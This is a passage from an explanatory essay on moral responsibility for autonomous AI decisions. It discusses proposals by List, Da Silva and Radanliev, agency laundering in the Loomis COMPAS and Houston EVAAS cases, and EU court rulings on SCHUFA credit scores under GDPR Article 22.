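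The Stage 3 system may have enough control over its orders, but it makes no judgements about right and wrong. It also lacks relevant knowledge, such as whether a patient has refused a transfer. Stage 4 adds information about how well treatments work, but this doesn't help the system judge right and wrong. The Stage 5 system comes a little closer when it lowers the weekend cost of intensive care because the higher cost conflicts with equal treatment. But it would resolve a conflict between two rules for ordering bandages in the same way, so this is weak evidence of moral judgement.

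List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. Insurance or reserved funds could guarantee that victims receive compensation. To make a system capable of moral judgement, developers could program moral rules into it or train it on examples of good decisions. It is easier to check in advance that a system will follow explicit rules, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Where a responsible system is unrealistic, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong.

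In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, the legal scholar Michael Da Silva objects to both parts of the proposal. He argues that requiring moral judgement would keep useful systems out of hospitals. Doctors also make harmful mistakes, and a medical system might make fewer of them without any capacity for moral judgement. Regulators could monitor its performance and withdraw it if necessary.

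Da Silva also considers it unfair to transfer responsibility. The gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, so making someone answer for the whole harm holds them accountable for more than they did. Company directors have at least agreed to their role and have some control over the company. The developers of an adaptive medical system can't fully predict how it will change after they sell it, and the hospital may not notice every change. He would prefer no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without making anyone liable.

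His first objection is strong. If the Stage 3 system's fluids cut the risk from 0.20 to 0.14, banning the system until it could reason morally might mean six more deteriorations per 100 such patients, assuming they would otherwise get no treatment. His objection to strict liability is less convincing, because someone can have to pay without being to blame, as in the shipowner's case. A hospital that saves money by running the system overnight could reasonably bear the cost of its errors, and would then have a financial reason to look for them. No-fault insurance would give the hospital less reason to do so unless the premiums depended on its record.

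### Delegated agency

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, argues that responsibility never passes to the system but remains with the people who designed it and delegated the task. Radanliev distinguishes artificial agency, in which a system appears to pursue goals but is following programmed or trained objectives, from moral agency, which requires an understanding of norms. An artificial agent has delegated agency when people authorise it to act for a particular purpose and set limits on it.

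Radanliev compares modern AI with the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay protector that its maker could deactivate. A driverless car acts too fast for anyone to intervene, but he argues that this changes only the timing of human responsibility. People must exercise it before the car drives, through design and testing, and afterwards, through investigations and liability. He attributes responsibility gaps to organisations that divide the work among many people without recording who decided what.

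He lists five requirements for proper delegation. The first four translate easily to the ward:

- auditability: the hospital logs every table of losses and every change to the objective;
- interruptibility: a nurse can stop the system;
- reversibility: the hospital tries the system on one ward first and can restore an earlier version;
- capability bounding: the ordering system limits how much fluid a patient can receive.

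The fifth, monitoring of computing power, concerns the training of the most advanced AI models.

These requirements are useful whatever one thinks about moral agency. The claim that responsibility always stays with humans is less certain, because it depends partly on Radanliev's definition of moral agency and his view that it requires consciousness. List could accept Radanliev's account for today's systems and still reject it for a future system that met List's three conditions. The account also leaves open how much blame each person deserves. If the supplier, the engineers and the nurses had all taken reasonable care, perhaps nobody would be to blame for the patient's deterioration.

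### The Loomis case

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a reoffending risk score that some American courts use. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and said he had driven the car only afterwards, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. He was convicted of fleeing an officer and of an offence involving the car. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge referred to these ratings when sentencing him.

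Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, note that the company behind COMPAS warned against using it for sentencing. Researchers associated with the company had found it accurate in about 68% of cases. The COMPAS questionnaire asked about things that defendants can't control, such as whether a parent had ever been in prison. Loomis could not find out how the score combined his answers, because the formula was a trade secret. The score may not have changed his sentence, but Rubel and colleagues argue that he still had a moral claim to understand how the court had assessed him.

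The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and found that the trial judge had given the COMPAS score "little or no weight". It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must have independent reasons for the sentence, and reports that contain a score must warn about its limitations.

### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues use the Loomis case to test an idea they call agency laundering. People launder their agency when they use a tool or another person to hide their own part in a decision, so that nobody asks them to explain it. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She could do this herself, but she appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it. When colleagues complain, she says the committee decided.

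A hospital manager could do something similar by secretly cutting the Stage 3 multiplier, as the engineer did, to reduce spending on treatment. If a patient then deteriorated for lack of fluids, the manager could tell the family that the system had made an objective assessment. The table applies the five conditions for agency laundering to both cases.

| Condition | Head of department | Hospital manager |
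|---|---|---|
| Is morally responsible for the matter | Controls the curriculum | Controls treatment policy |
| Gives something else a causal role | Appoints a committee | Has the system place orders |
| Attributes qualities such as neutrality to it | Presents the committee as impartial | Calls the system objective |
| Obscures their own causal role this way | Hides that she arranged the result | Hides the new multiplier |
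| Fails to account for the decision as a result | Never gives her reasons | Never explains why costs now count for more |

Delegating a decision is not in itself laundering. If the head of department had appointed the committee because she sincerely believed in democratic decisions, she would only have to explain why she appointed it, even if she could guess how it would vote.

Rubel and colleagues find laundering in Houston, where the school district used a secret formula called EVAAS to rate teachers. The district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated "ineffective". It defended the formula as a reliable measure of students' progress, but much of that progress depends on things other than the teacher, so teachers who lost their jobs received a misleading explanation.

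They reach a different conclusion about Loomis, because the trial judge gave other reasons for the sentence and the Supreme Court made clear that sentencing remains the judge's responsibility. Whether this works in practice is uncertain. The law professor Christopher Slobogin says in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely. A judge might sincerely list independent reasons without realising how much the score had influenced the sentence.

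### What the word "agent" can hide

Calling the whole hospital system an agent could make laundering easier, because the word suggests that the system considered the patient's case and made its own decision. The manager's excuse would sound better as "the agent decided" than as "a formula produced a number". Véliz quotes the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who calls such terms "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring in human concepts that do not apply to the machine.

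But people can launder their agency without calling a system an agent, as Houston did with a score that was no more an agent than the ward score. Calling something an agent also doesn't have to excuse anyone. A nurse is an agent, but the hospital is still responsible for hiring her and for the instructions it gives her.

Refusing to call a system an agent can also mislead people. If the manager described the Stage 3 system as "only a calculator", the family might assume that a doctor had chosen the treatment, when the software had placed the order at three in the morning. The manager would inform them better by saying who wrote the objective, who could have stopped the order and whether anyone was monitoring the system.

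### When a score is a legal decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a version of the calculator argument before the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked how the agency had calculated her score, but it would not reveal the weight it gave each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

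Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a credit score, the calculation is itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law's protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not be required to explain it.

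The court built on this ruling in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). It held that people affected by such decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to clarify when companies may make fully automated decisions. The 2023 ruling stands unless the court departs from it or new legislation overrides it.

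The ruling does not imply that a credit score is an agent. Suppose one bank refuses everyone with a score below a cutoff, while another treats the score as a minor factor alongside payslips and an interview. The same score could legally count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second, because the banks use it differently. The legal duties also fall on SCHUFA, not on its formula. The ward score might count as a decision too if staff denied intensive care to everyone below 0.15, but it would still have no options to compare and no goal.
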